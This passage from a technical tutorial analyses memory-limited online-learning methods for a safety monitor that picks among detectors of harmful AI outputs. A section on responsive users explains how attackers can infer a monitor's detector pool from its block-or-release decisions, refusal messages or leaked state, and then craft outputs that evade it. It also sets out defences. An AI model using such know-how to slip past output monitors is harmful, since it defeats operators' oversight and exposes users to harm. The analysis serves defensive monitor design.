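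### Why one extra detector must not change the pool

The covering rule creates a new difficulty because it lets newer detectors help to evict older ones. Peng and Zhang imagined adding the best detector to the pool and worked out when the monitor would evict it. They could do this because the eviction date depended only on older detectors. Under the covering rule, it also depends on detectors that the monitor draws later.

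The best detector's arrival could even affect whether the pool later covers it. Suppose its arrival leads the monitor to evict detector Y. Without Y, the pool no longer covers detector Z, so Z stays and later helps to cover the best detector. In the real run, where the best detector never joined, the monitor may have evicted Z long before. The real pool may therefore lack the detectors that cover the best one in the imagined run, so we can't conclude that the real pool did well. Peng and Rubinstein describe fixing this as perhaps the hardest part of their work.

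Their solution is to make evictions almost insensitive to any one added detector:

1. The monitor divides its pool into layers. The bottom layer holds the newest detectors, and each higher layer holds detectors from a stretch of time about twice as long.
2. At set times it merges a layer into the one above. A detector takes part in only about log T merges during the whole run, rather than in a test after every period.
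3. In each merge, the monitor estimates the number of detectors by counting a small random sample of them.
4. If there are too many, it picks another small random sample, called the filter set, and evicts every detector that the filter set covers. The members of the filter set stay.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the merged layer is small enough.

A detector affects the others in the pool only if the monitor picks it for a count or a filter set. The samples are so small that a detector has at least a 50% chance of never being picked while it is in the pool. A detector that is never picked is called passive, though the monitor can still evict it.

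The argument now works because we can imagine adding a passive copy of the best detector at any time without changing the rest of the pool. If the pool would cover the copy, the real pool did well over that stretch. If the copy would survive to the end, the period is bad. There can be only about n bad periods, ignoring logarithmic factors, because with more, the random draws would almost certainly have added many copies of the best detector, making the pool larger than the proof allows.

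### From one pool to the final bound

With b rounds in each period, these steps give a regret of about nb + T/√b. The first term comes from the bad periods and the second from relearning the weights. The best choice of b gives a regret of about n^(1/3)T^(2/3), or about 464,000 in the running example.

Peng and Rubinstein improve this by running the method with many period lengths at once, each half as long as the one before. If a long period is bad, some of the shorter periods inside it may still be good, so the monitor need not lose all of it. When a pool with short periods restarts, its detectors move to a pool with longer periods.

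Detectors now enter and leave at many different times, so ordinary multiplicative weights with a restart in each period no longer works. Peng and Rubinstein replace it with a method whose regret against every detector, over any part of that detector's stay in the pool, is proportional to the square root of that part's length. They call these detectors monocarpic experts, after plants that flower only once, because each has a single stay.

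Together these changes bring the regret down to about √(nT). To make use of more memory, the monitor splits the detectors into about S groups, runs a separate copy of the algorithm on each, and uses multiplicative weights to choose among the groups. Each group has only n/S detectors, so the final regret is about

R ≈ √(nT/S)

This matches the lower bound for independent draws up to logarithmic factors, so by these formulas, traffic in arbitrary order is no harder than independent draws. The result doesn't cover users who react to the monitor, a case Peng and Rubinstein treat separately.

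### What the logarithmic factors hide

The omitted logarithmic factors can be very large. In Peng and Rubinstein's proof, the algorithm for a single group may need on the order of (log nT)²² words of memory. In the running example, the natural logarithm of nT is about 25, so (log nT)²² is about 10³¹, while a full record takes only 100,000 words.

The theorem applies only if the memory is at least this large but no larger than n. If we ignore constants and set T equal to n, meeting both conditions requires more than 10⁵² detectors, so the theorem guarantees nothing for any real monitor.

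The algorithm would also be useless if an operator ran it exactly as written. It evicts detectors only once a merged layer contains roughly (log nT)⁹ of them, or about 4 trillion. In a million rounds, the monitor would draw at most a couple of million, counting repeats. It would therefore never evict any, and its pool would grow until it used more memory than a full record.

These numbers come from the way the proof works and don't show how large a pool has to be. The simple version of the covering rule keeps at most 21 detectors. An operator could choose much lower thresholds for the layered version, and it might work well, but the theorem would no longer apply.

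None of the three papers appears to report an experiment, and none of the algorithms seems to have a public implementation. Peng and Rubinstein note that the computation per round grows in proportion to the memory, so speed should not be a problem with a small pool.

More recent theory extends these results to monitors that get less feedback. Braverman and colleagues prove a regret bound of about nT^(2/3) for a monitor that can run only one detector per round, with memory that grows only as a power of log nT. In the running example this bound is a billion, and it falls below T only after about 10¹⁵ rounds. Brukhim and colleagues show that average regret can shrink towards zero with very little memory when the monitor learns only the loss of the detector it followed.

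### Trying the rules on past data

An operator who wants to experiment should probably start with Aamand and colleagues' eviction rule and a single period length. This is the simplest option to program because it needs only a total and an arrival time for each detector, and its pool is small even with a low tolerance. The test should replay past outputs in their original order, because shuffling them would remove the waves and quiet periods that the rule is meant to handle.

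The monitor can run this method alongside the simpler one described earlier, ordinary multiplicative weights on a fixed random sample, which never evicts a good detector. It can then use multiplicative weights to decide which of the two to follow in each round, as the papers do to combine pools, so the operator doesn't have to choose in advance. Over a million rounds, this adds at most about 590 expected mistakes to those of whichever method does better. The detector that the operator already uses could equally take the place of the simpler method, which would limit the damage if a changing pool worked badly.

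## When users respond to the monitor

Pool methods can fail badly when users learn from the monitor's decisions. Attackers who see which outputs are blocked can gradually learn which detectors are in the pool, and then produce outputs that those detectors misjudge. A sequence of outputs fixed in advance can't be tailored this way, because it can't depend on which detectors the monitor happens to draw.

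In the worst case, the attackers know the pool exactly and can make its detectors wrong and all the others right. Suppose the pool always holds 1,000 of the 100,000 detectors in the running example. The monitor follows one of these 1,000, so it is wrong in all million rounds. But only 1% of the detectors are wrong in each round, so the average detector makes 10,000 mistakes and the best makes no more than that. The regret is therefore at least 990,000. Drawing new pools doesn't help if the attackers learn each one immediately. Woodruff, Zhang and Zhou, in *On Robust Streaming for Learning with Experts*, the conference version of their earlier paper, point out that the algorithms of Srinivas and colleagues and of Peng and Zhang could be vulnerable to this attack.

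Attackers need time to learn which detectors are in a pool, because each decision to release or block reveals at most one bit. If the monitor always followed the same detector, attackers could in principle identify it among 100,000 after about 17 decisions. Identifying a whole pool of 1,000 detectors takes at least 8,000 decisions. However, a pool can stay in use for 100,000 rounds, and attackers only need to know the few detectors that the monitor follows most often.

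A full record protects the monitor from this. Attackers can still make the detectors with the highest weights fail, but those detectors then lose weight while the others keep theirs, so the monitor relies more on the others. A monitor with a small pool has no record of the detectors outside that pool.

The proofs for small pools also fail when users respond to the monitor. Peng and Zhang imagine adding the best detector to the pool and work out when the monitor would evict it. This requires the traffic to be the same whether or not the detector is added. Attackers who respond to the monitor could let the best detector succeed while it is outside the pool, then defeat it once the monitor starts to follow it.

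Real attackers have less control than the theory assumes. An output that fools 1,000 randomly drawn detectors would probably fool most of the others too, because many detectors share a probe. The best detector would then do badly too, so regret would be smaller, but users would be no safer.

### What the attackers can see

The amount of memory a monitor needs depends on what the attackers can observe. The papers consider three levels.

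| What the attackers see | Studied by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | Woodruff and colleagues | A user who rewords a request after each refusal |
| Which detector the monitor followed in each past round | Peng and Rubinstein | A user whose refusal messages identify the rule that the output broke |
| The probability of each detector in the current round | Peng and Zhang | An insider, or someone who has copied the monitor's stored state |

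A real refusal message would usually give only the category of harm. In the running example, this narrows the search from 100,000 detectors to 2,000. A predictable random number generator would be worse than a leaked state, because attackers could work out the monitor's next choice as well as its probabilities.

At every level, the theory lets the attackers choose each detector's verdict and the label, but a real user controls only the request. Real services may therefore need less memory than the theory's minimums. The bounds also apply to ordinary regret, which does not account for how the attackers would have behaved if the monitor had followed a different detector.

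### The price of revealing past choices

Peng and Rubinstein give an algorithm for attackers who know which detectors the monitor followed in the past. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret is about

R ≈ max{ √(nT/S), √n × T/S }

The first term is the regret for traffic in arbitrary order. The second is the extra regret when attackers respond to the monitor, and it is larger whenever S is less than T. It corresponds to an average regret of √n/S, however long the monitor runs. A monitor can therefore make up for a small memory by running longer when traffic is fixed, but not when attackers respond.

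In the running example, √n is about 316. With 316 words, the bound allows the monitor to be wrong in every round, and with 3,160 words the average regret is about 10%.

Peng and Rubinstein also prove that a monitor needs at least on the order of √n/ε words of memory to get its average regret well below ε². With S words, its average regret therefore can't be much less than n/S². Together, the two results mean that about √n words are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, for average regret to shrink towards zero.

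The table compares average regret for fixed traffic and for attackers who see past choices, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The lower bound for fixed traffic also applies to these attackers, so the third column uses the higher of the two lower bounds.

| Words of memory S | Fixed traffic | Responding attackers, at least | Responding attackers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 | 1.8% | 100% | 100% |
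| 1,000 | 1.0% | 10% | 32% |
| 3,160 | 0.56% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.32% | 0.32% | 3.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.32% |

The last two columns leave a gap for most amounts of memory. Woodruff and colleagues quote the lower bound as √n/δ, which would close the gap, but the theorem gives only √n/√δ.

If 1% of the outputs are harmful, a monitor that flags nothing has an average regret of at most 1%. With 100,000 detectors, the algorithm needs about 31,600 words of memory to guarantee the same bound, which is nearly a third of the full record. There is therefore little reason to use it in this case.

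It could save much more memory with the 5 billion pairs of detectors considered earlier. An average regret of 1% would require about 50 million words, or 400 MB, compared with 40 GB for the full record. Since S is then larger than T, the attackers' responses add nothing to the bound.

### Where √n comes from

A simplified argument shows why √n is a natural amount of memory. Suppose the monitor divides the million rounds into 3,160 periods of about 316 rounds each. In each period, it tests 316 randomly drawn detectors. It records their losses but doesn't follow their predictions, so the attackers can't tell which detectors are being tested. A detector counts as useful in a period if it does clearly better than the monitor.

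First suppose that at most 316 of the 100,000 detectors are useful in each period. On average, at most one of the detectors on trial is useful, so the monitor has enough memory to keep every useful one it finds. After 3,160 periods, it has kept at most about 3,160 detectors. It runs multiplicative weights on the ones it has kept.

The best detector has a 1 in 316 chance of being on trial in any period, so the monitor misses it in about 316 periods in which it was useful before finding it. Those periods contain about 100,000 rounds, or 10% of the run, which accounts for the 10% regret. Once the monitor has found it, attackers can't increase the regret by defeating the best detector, because that raises the detector's total loss too.

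If more than 316 detectors are useful, the monitor may not have room to keep all the useful ones it finds. But a random sample of 316 probably includes at least one useful detector, so the monitor can try following fresh samples. This is harder because the attackers can see which sampled detectors it follows. Woodruff and colleagues describe how Peng and Rubinstein's algorithm rotates between groups of detectors so that attackers can't cause high regret by defeating a detector right after the monitor selects it.

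Peng and Rubinstein prove the lower bound using attackers who target the monitor's recent choices. Their proof combines set disjointness, the problem used earlier to show that naming the best detector takes a lot of memory, with direct-product theorems. These theorems show that anyone who tries to solve many copies of a problem with too little communication will almost certainly fail on at least one.

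### When attackers know the current probabilities

Memory of √n is not enough for low regret against an adversary who knows the monitor's current probabilities of choosing each detector. Peng and Zhang prove this by treating monitoring as a zero-sum game. The monitor chooses a detector, and the adversary plays its best response to the monitor's probabilities. If the monitor had low regret, its average loss would be close to the lowest that any player in its position could guarantee.

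Peng and Zhang construct a large family of such games in which any one set of probabilities works well in only a few games. A memory of S bits has 2^S possible states, and each state produces one set of probabilities. If there are too many games for these states to cover, then in at least one game none of the sets works well, and the adversary can exploit the monitor in every round.

For an average regret of ε, the argument shows that the monitor needs at least about (log₂ n)/ε bits of memory, with this bound capped at n bits. This is a weak requirement in the running example, where ε = 0.01 gives about 1,660 bits, or 26 words of 64 bits. Peng and Rubinstein report that their own method gives a much stronger result, in which the monitor needs memory proportional to n for its average regret to vanish at all.

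An operator who expects attackers to obtain the monitor's state should therefore keep the full record. Multiplicative weights still meets its usual regret bound when attackers have the state, as long as they can't predict the next random choice.

### A method without randomness

A monitor that uses no randomness responds to any given sequence in exactly one way, so anyone with its code could work out its responses and plan a whole attack in advance as a fixed sequence. Any guarantee that holds for arbitrary order therefore also covers attackers who respond to the monitor, including those who can read its memory.

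Woodruff and colleagues analyse a simple method of this kind. The monitor lists the detectors in a fixed order and runs majority elimination on the first k, following their majority vote and deleting every detector that is wrong. When none are left, it moves to the next k, and after the last detector it returns to the start of the list.

With pools of 1,000 detectors, the monitor makes at most 10 mistakes per pool, or 1,000 in each pass through the 100 pools. It can complete a pass only if the best detector makes a mistake during that pass. If the best detector makes M mistakes in total, the monitor therefore makes at most 1,000 × (M + 1).

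If M = 9, this is 10,000 mistakes, or 1% of the rounds. If M = 99, it is 10%, and if M is 1,000 or more, the guarantee is useless. The monitor needs only about 130 bytes of memory to store its place in the list and one bit for each detector in the pool.

The dependence on M reflects the earlier minimum of nM/(δT) for monitors without randomness. A larger M requires more memory, even though it also allows the monitor to make more mistakes for the same regret. This is because the monitor must store more about each detector before ruling it out when even the best detector makes many mistakes. If the best detector is almost perfect, one mistake is strong evidence against any other detector.

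Woodruff and colleagues prove that the same minimum applies to randomized monitors whose chance of failure shrinks exponentially with T. Such reliability would be an easy way to deal with attackers who respond, because a monitor almost certain to succeed on every fixed sequence would also succeed on every way the interaction could unfold. But this approach saves no memory compared with a monitor that uses no randomness.

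### Hiding the pool behind a vote

Woodruff and colleagues also give a randomized algorithm that hides its pools with differential privacy, which adds randomness so that a result reveals very little about any one input. The monitor runs many independent copies of Srinivas and colleagues' majority-vote method, each with its own pool, and takes a private median of their decisions. For yes-or-no decisions, this median is a majority vote with some noise. An attacker who sees the result learns little about the pool in any one copy.

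The small leaks add up roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. To keep the total small over T rounds, the monitor needs noise equivalent to about √T votes. It therefore needs somewhat more than √T copies, so that the noise rarely changes the outcome. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total memory is about n/(δ√T).

With δ = 0.1, this formula gives only 1,000 words in the running example, but the formal theorem applies only if δ is above about 0.52. At that level, the monitor would run about 25,000 copies with about 1,600 detectors each. That makes 40 million entries, 400 times as many as in a full record.

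The guarantee also requires an almost perfect detector, one that makes at most five mistakes over a million rounds, even at the highest possible δ. According to the formulas, the algorithm uses less memory than the method without randomness only if M is above √T, which is 1,000 here, so it saves no memory at this scale.

### An experiment with an attacker who sees everything

Woodruff and colleagues used a simulation to test the version of the method that has no randomness against an attacker who can see the monitor's internal state. They compared it with a version that draws each new pool at random from all the detectors. Both versions delete a detector after its first mistake. The attacker makes every detector in the current pool fail, and stops once every detector has made at least M mistakes.

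They used two settings, M = 20 with 1,000 rounds and M = 10 with 10,000 rounds. For each, they tried seven target regrets between 5% and 35% and repeated every run 20 times. The results are for 100,000 detectors, although the description of the set-up gives 10,000.

On average, the random version made between 1.98 and 3.06 times as many mistakes as the fixed order, depending on the setting. In individual runs, the ratio ranged from 1.9 to 3.29.

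Most of this difference seems to arise because random draws pick some detectors much less often than others. A fixed order puts every detector in a pool 10 times in 10 passes through the list. With random draws, a calculation for small pools shows that the average detector must be drawn about 30 times before the least-drawn of 100,000 has been drawn 10 times. This predicts a ratio of about 3, very close to the highest average ratio in the experiment.

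The attacker could see the pools in both versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding a pool helps. It suggests that a monitor should go through all its detectors before repeating any. An operator can do this and still make the order hard to guess by shuffling the list with a secret key. The mistake bound holds for any order, and shuffling takes almost no extra memory because the monitor can regenerate the order from the key.

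### Fresh randomness, secrecy and slower feedback

Fresh randomness works well when the monitor keeps a full record, because attackers who know all the weights still can't predict which detector it will choose next. It offers less protection when the pool is small, because attackers may be able to defeat every detector in it. The pool therefore has to change too, but Peng and Rubinstein's lower bound shows that even this can't work with much less than √n memory.

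**Secrecy** has partial support from the theorems. Attackers who know the monitor's current probabilities force it to use memory proportional to n, so an operator with a low-memory monitor should protect its stored state. Using the same refusal message for every blocked output, to hide which detector the monitor followed, also seems sensible, but no theorem shows how much memory this saves. Peng and Rubinstein's lower bound doesn't apply to attackers who see only decisions, and Woodruff and colleagues leave open whether a monitor can handle such attackers with as little memory as it needs for fixed traffic.

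Hiding information can also increase regret. In *Private Online Prediction from Experts*, Asi and colleagues (2023) prove that under differential privacy, the lowest possible regret is much higher against an adaptive adversary than against a fixed sequence. Without the privacy requirement, this gap disappears. The requirement protects the data rather than a pool of detectors, so the result suggests a similar risk for the monitor but does not prove it.

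**Slower feedback**, where attackers learn the monitor's decisions only after many rounds, could help. None of these papers seems to analyse this defence, but a guarantee follows from Peng and Rubinstein's result for fixed traffic. If every decision stays hidden for d rounds, the monitor can divide the run into blocks of d rounds and start each with new pools and new random numbers. Within a block, the attackers can't respond to anything the monitor has done since the block began, so the traffic is effectively fixed in advance.

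Adding up the blocks gives an average regret of about √(n/(Sd)), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is lower than √n/S if the delay is longer than S rounds. With 1,000 words of memory and a delay of 10,000 rounds, the average regret would be about 10% instead of 32%. The labels must still reach the monitor promptly.

A delay like this is hard to arrange in a live chat service, because users see immediately whether they got an answer. It is more realistic when the monitor only flags outputs for later review and the operator acts on the flags in batches, for example by suspending accounts once a week. The harmful outputs would already have reached users by then, so the operator could use this defence only where releasing outputs before review is acceptable.

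## Following detectors whose reliability changes

Regret over a whole run can be low even when a detector has stopped working. In the running example, suppose users change how they write after 900,000 rounds. Detector G was almost always right before the change and is often wrong after it, while detector H improves. Every other detector is wrong in 40% of the rounds throughout.

| Rounds | Mistakes of G | Mistakes of H |
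|---|---|---|
| 1–900,000 | 9,000 (1%) | 90,000 (10%) |
| 900,001–1,000,000 | 30,000 (30%) | 2,000 (2%) |
| Total | 39,000 | 92,000 |

G makes the fewest mistakes in total, so a monitor that always follows G has zero regret. But in the last 100,000 rounds, the monitor makes 28,000 more mistakes than H.

Multiplicative weights with a full record does little better. By the time the detectors' reliability changes, H has made 81,000 more mistakes than G. After that, H makes 28 fewer mistakes than G every 100 rounds, so it needs about 289,000 rounds to catch up, and the monitor is still following G when the run ends.

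### Regret over a window

Window regret counts only the last W rounds. At round t, it is

Σ ℓₛ(iₛ) − minᵢ Σ ℓₛ(i), with both sums over the rounds s from t − W + 1 to t.

The benchmark is the detector that did best in that window, so it can change as the window moves. The monitor's window regret for the whole run is the highest value over all t. In the example, a monitor that always follows G has a window regret of 28,000 for W = 100,000.

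Interval regret is the same difference measured over any stretch of rounds. *Online Learning* (2019), a textbook, points out that a single limit for stretches of all lengths must be at least of order √T, which is no use for stretches of √T rounds or fewer. A good guarantee therefore has to set a smaller limit for shorter stretches.

W can also reflect how long an operator may keep data. For example, Braverman and colleagues report that ChatGPT stores conversations for at most 30 days.

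### Sharing a little weight in every round

The classical remedy keeps a full record but stops any detector's weight from becoming too small. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, adapted multiplicative weights in this way, still with one weight per detector. After each label, the monitor does the following:

1. It lowers the weights as usual, multiplying each by exp(−ηℓᵢ), and rescales them to add up to 1. Call the results vᵢ.
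2. It takes a small fraction α of the total weight and divides it equally among all n detectors, so the probability of following detector i becomes (1 − α)vᵢ + α/n.

With three detectors, weights of 0.98, 0.02 and 0, and α = 0.03, the new weights are about 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) describes a version in which weight moves from each detector only to the others, which is equivalent to using a slightly different α.

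No detector's weight can now fall below α/n, so a detector that improves doesn't have to make up for its whole past. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove that with the best α and η, the expected regret in any window of up to W rounds is at most

√( (W/2) × ln(e × n × W) )

Here e is about 2.718. For W = 100,000 this is about 1,100 mistakes, or 1.1% of the window. The best settings are roughly α = 1/100,000 and η = 0.044. With these settings, H's weight is at least 10⁻¹⁰ when the change happens, and H overtakes G once it has made about 525 fewer mistakes than G since the change. That takes fewer than 2,000 rounds instead of 289,000.

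Reacting faster raises the bound on mistakes when the detectors' reliability doesn't change. With these settings, the bound over the million rounds is about 6,000 mistakes, compared with 2,400 for ordinary multiplicative weights. Most of the increase comes from the higher learning rate, which makes the monitor respond more to chance.

We can also compare the monitor with a plan that changes detectors. To make this comparison, *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) splits the rounds into segments, chooses a detector for each, and adds up their losses. In the example, the best plan with one change follows G and then H, and makes 11,000 mistakes. If the operator tunes the method for one change, the bound of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues limits the monitor to about 5,100 more mistakes than this plan. The monitor's total of at most about 16,100 would be less than half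 of G's 39,000, although it doesn't know in advance when the change will come or which detector will be better afterwards.

For losses like squared error, where a monitor can gain by averaging predictions, Herbster and Warmuth give a smaller regret bound for a plan with k changes. The bound is of order k ln n + k ln(L/k), where L is the plan's own loss, and it doesn't grow with the length of the run. It can't apply to the mistakes counted here, because regret measured in mistakes can grow as √T even without any changes.

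The method is easy to add to an existing monitor. It still needs 400 kB for 100,000 detectors, but the monitor must now store the weights themselves because it can no longer calculate them from total losses. It can safely store each weight in 4 bytes because the weights can't become extremely small. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also show that enforcing a minimum weight works about as well as sharing.

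### Why restarting copies at checkpoints fails

A monitor with little memory can't store all these weights, and the low-memory methods designed for whole runs don't guarantee that it does well within a shorter window. Braverman and colleagues explain that Peng and Rubinstein's layered pool keeps detectors with good long-run records, so the monitor has to follow them even when they do badly for a while.

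A common way to adapt a streaming algorithm to a window is to run several copies that start at different times, called checkpoints. When two neighbouring copies give similar results, the algorithm deletes one. It then uses a copy that started close to the beginning of the window. This works well for many statistics, but Braverman and colleagues identify two problems with using it here.

Each copy needs to run its own detectors, so the number of queries grows with the number of copies. Accuracy is also a problem, because the usual method keeps the number of copies small by letting results differ by a constant factor, such as 2. If the best detector is wrong in 10% of a window of W = 1,000,000 rounds, a factor of 2 allows 100,000 extra mistakes. Regret of order √W, or 1,000, would require a new checkpoint after about every 1,000 mistakes. That could mean about 1,000 copies, and more for longer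 windows.

### Two detectors per round

Braverman and colleagues solve both problems with two queries per round. The monitor follows one detector and tests another, whose verdict it does not act on. Their regret bound for every window of W rounds is about

R ≈ √(nW)

ignoring logarithmic factors, for outputs in arbitrary order and W of at least n. The memory grows only as a power of the logarithm of the run length. An earlier two-query method, from 2024, has a similar regret bound but keeps a record for every detector.

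The new method starts from Peng and Rubinstein's pool. The monitor adds randomly drawn detectors at the start of each period and evicts those that others cover, meaning that a combination of other detectors has done about as well. The original method runs every detector in the pool in every round. The new one estimates their losses instead:

1. The monitor follows one detector from the pool, with higher probability for those with lower estimated losses.
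2. It picks a test detector from the pool at random, with equal probabilities.
3. When the label arrives, it multiplies the test detector's loss by the size of the pool and adds the result to that detector's estimated total.
4. It doesn't use the loss of the detector it followed to update any estimate.

Suppose the pool holds 20 detectors for 10,000 rounds. The monitor tests each about 500 times and counts every mistake it sees as 20. If a detector is wrong in 500 of the 10,000 rounds, its estimated total is 500 on average, but is typically off by about 100. This error grows as the square root of the number of rounds, so it shrinks relative to the number of rounds. The eviction rule allows for the error by requiring a detector to beat the combination by a larger margin to stay in the pool.

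With a single pool and a fixed period length, regret grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds. The monitor reduces this growth by also running copies with shorter periods, as in Peng and Rubinstein's method. A second copy lowers it to T^(4/7), and further copies lower it to T^(8/15) and eventually close to √T.

The proof depends on the monitor ignoring the loss of the detector it follows, though this seems wasteful. If the monitor learned from that loss, its choice of copy in one round would affect what each copy knew later. The copies' errors would then depend on one another, and nobody could analyse them separately. The monitor instead learns from test queries, so its earlier choices of which copy to follow have no effect on what the copies learn. Half the tests go to random detectors in the pools. The other half go to the detector that a randomly chosen copy would have followed, which shows how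 well that copy is doing.

### From one run to every window

To cover every window, the monitor runs one version of the method for each block length: 2 rounds, 4, 8 and so on. Each version restarts when its block ends. Because the lengths double, a million rounds need only about 20 versions. An outer method gives each version a weight. It raises the weight when tests suggest that the version would have lost less than the current mixture, and resets it when the version's block ends.

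Any window can be split into a few of these blocks, with no more than two of any length. For example, rounds 7 to 22 split into rounds 7–8, 9–16, 17–20 and 21–22. The version for each block does nearly as well as the best detector in that block, and the outer method does nearly as well as that version. Most of the total regret comes from the longest blocks, so the total is still about √(nW).

The versions take turns using the test query, so 20 versions don't need 20 queries, but the estimates are noisier. If each version had a single pool of 20 detectors, the monitor would test any one detector only about once in 800 rounds and would have to count each mistake found as 800. Over a million rounds, the estimate for a detector with a 5% error rate would typically be off by about 6,300 mistakes. The omitted logarithmic factors include this noise.

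A monitor can easily make the test query. It can run the test detector after releasing or blocking the output, so the user doesn't wait longer, and it only has to keep the output until the test detector has run. It can then use the label to compute the losses of both detectors.

### Why one detector per round is not enough

With one query, the monitor can test a detector only by following it, so every test of a poor detector may cause a mistake. Suppose G's error rate is always 10% and H's is usually 50%. At those rates, following H instead of G adds an average of 0.4 mistakes per round. To keep its regret to at most 400 over a million rounds, the monitor can follow H only about 1,000 times.

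If we divide the run into 2,000 blocks of 500 rounds, the monitor tests H once every two blocks on average, so in some block it has at least a 50% chance of never testing H. If H makes no mistakes in that block, the monitor probably won't detect this and will make about 50 more mistakes than H, or 10% of the block's rounds. Testing more often would prevent this but raise the regret over the whole run.

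*Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems* (2022) uses the same argument for a problem in which each observation adds to the learner's loss. The learner must observe rarely to keep regret low over long intervals, but often to keep it low over short ones. For detectors, Braverman and colleagues cite a 2015 theorem that rules out interval regret of order |I|^(1−ε) for any fixed ε above 0, where |I| is the length of the interval. Regret must therefore grow almost as fast as the interval. A test query removes the conflict because it lets the monitor test H without following it.

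Braverman and colleagues also apply this limit to a single fixed W, but they don't prove that step, and it appears to be wrong. A monitor that needs low regret only in windows of one length can test often enough for that length, if a higher regret over the whole run is acceptable. It can use weight sharing with one query by dividing the loss of the detector it followed by the probability of following it, and counting the other detectors' losses as zero. The proof for weight sharing then gives an expected regret of at most about √(2nW ln(enW)) in any given window.

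This method doesn't help in the running example because, with 100,000 detectors, its bound is below W only for windows longer than about 5.6 million rounds. It also needs a full record.

### One detector per round over a whole run

An operator might still be limited to a single query if each detector is a large language model. Braverman and colleagues give two results for this case, both about regret over the whole run.

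Their general method follows a random detector in a small fraction γ of the T rounds and learns only from those rounds. These tests cause up to γT mistakes, and the errors in the estimated losses are of order √(T/γ). The two quantities are equal when γ = T^(−1/3). For a million rounds, γ is then 1% and each quantity is 10,000. The full bound is the nT^(2/3) mentioned earlier, which is too high to be useful with 100,000 detectors.

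They call this strictly stronger than an earlier method from 2021, which has a regret of about n^(1/4)T^(3/4) with √n words of memory, but it is stronger only for runs of more than n⁹ rounds. Ignoring constants, the earlier bound in the running example is about 560,000 mistakes, and the new one is a billion.

The other method lowers the regret to about √(nT), but requires the best detector's losses to be in random order. The other detectors can fail in any pattern. The method is also very simple:

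1. Set a target for the total loss, starting at √(nT).
2. Follow the first detector on the list. Keep following it as long as its error rate is consistent with the target, with a margin for bad luck that shrinks over time.
3. When its error rate is too high, move to the next detector.
4. At the end of the list, raise the target by √(nT) and return to the first detector.

The monitor stores only the current target, its position in the list, and counts of the current detector's rounds and mistakes. Once the target is high enough for the best detector, the monitor never drops that detector, because random order keeps its error rate steady. A worse detector can pass the test for a while only by making few mistakes. If the target is still well below the best detector's loss, the worse detector must have made fewer mistakes than the best one during that time, which makes up for some of its later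 mistakes.

In the running example, √(nT) is about 316,000, so the first target allows an error rate of 32%. The constants in the proof give each detector a trial of about 4,000 rounds, so a million rounds are enough to try only about 250 of the 100,000 detectors. The method might suit a short list of language models, with shorter trials than in the proof. It doesn't suit detectors whose reliability changes, because if the best detector gets worse halfway through, its mistakes don't come in random order.

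### How long the window must be

The two-query bound of √(nW) is below W only when W is larger than n. The table compares this bound with weight sharing for 100,000 detectors. The middle column leaves out logarithmic factors, while the last column includes all factors.

| Window W | Two queries, little memory | All detectors, full record |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 (100%) | 1,100 (1.1%) |
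| 1,000,000 | 316,000 (32%) | 3,600 (0.36%) |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 (10%) | 12,000 (0.12%) |

With two queries, reaching a regret of 1% would require a window of a billion labels, and a detector could stop working long before that window ends.

A better algorithm can't improve the middle column much. Over a million rounds, a monitor that tests one detector per round can test each of 100,000 detectors about ten times. Ten results estimate a detector's error rate to within about 30 percentage points, which is roughly the regret in the table. Braverman and colleagues cite a theorem that √(nW) is the lowest possible order of regret for any constant number of queries, even with unlimited memory.

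A monitor that can store only a few words faces the same limit even if it runs every detector, because the minimum regret of √(nT/S) is close to √(nT) when S is that small. For such a monitor, running two detectors instead of 100,000 weakens the guarantee only by logarithmic factors. Running only two weakens it much more for a monitor with more memory.

The logarithmic factors in the proofs are again enormous. The pool in the basic version can hold on the order of (log nT)¹⁰ detectors, about 10¹⁴ in the running example, so the method would never need to evict any there. Braverman and colleagues report no experiments, so nobody seems to know how a version with practical settings would perform.

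### Cutting the list of detectors first

The two-query bound depends on n/W, so shortening the list of detectors helps as much as lengthening the window by the same factor. With one threshold per probe, the running example has 2,000 detectors, and the bound for a window of a million labels falls from 32% to 4.5%. With 100 detectors, it is 1%.

An operator who keeps only the detectors with the best records so far could remove one that is about to become the best. In the example, H had the second-best record before the change, but a short list might have left it out if many others had been wrong in 5% of the rounds instead of 40%. It is safer to remove near-duplicates, such as neighbouring thresholds of the same probe, and to keep any detector that was clearly the best for some stretch of past traffic.

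With a short list, the monitor also has little reason to save memory. A full record for 2,000 detectors takes 8 kB, and with that record weight sharing has a bound of about 0.33% for the same window. If the detectors are probes, the monitor can run all of them, so weight sharing with a full record is clearly the better choice.

The case for saving memory was strongest with one record per customer, but the window method doesn't help there because each customer would need well over 100,000 labels within a single window. With 10,000 labels per window, the two-query bound is useless, while weight sharing with a full record has a bound of 3.3%. An operator who can't store a full record for each customer could run weight sharing on the same 1,000 detectors for everyone, using 4 kB per customer. This protects a customer in a given window only if at least one of those detectors does well on that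 customer's traffic during the window.

Running two detectors per round is most useful when the detectors are language models. With 100 detectors and a window of a million labels, weight sharing has a bound of about 3,100 mistakes but runs all 100 on every labelled output. A two-query method runs only two, with a bound of about 10,000 mistakes before logarithmic factors. The operator can store a total for each of 100 detectors, so the 2024 method with a full record would be enough.

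## Labels that are rare, late or missing

The bounds so far assume that the monitor receives a correct label for each output before the next one arrives. Few services can review outputs that quickly, and reviewers make mistakes. Even when labels are immediate and correct, the monitor has little to learn from if nearly all of them are "safe".

### When harm is rare

If only 1 output in 1,000 is unsafe (an assumed rate), instead of the 1 in 100 in earlier examples, the million outputs include 1,000 unsafe ones. A detector that never flags anything then makes 1,000 mistakes. With 1,000 words of memory, the low-memory bound is about 10,000 mistakes, so a monitor could miss every unsafe output, raise about 9,000 false alarms and still meet it. The full-record bound of 2,400 is also higher than the 1,000 mistakes made by never flagging anything.

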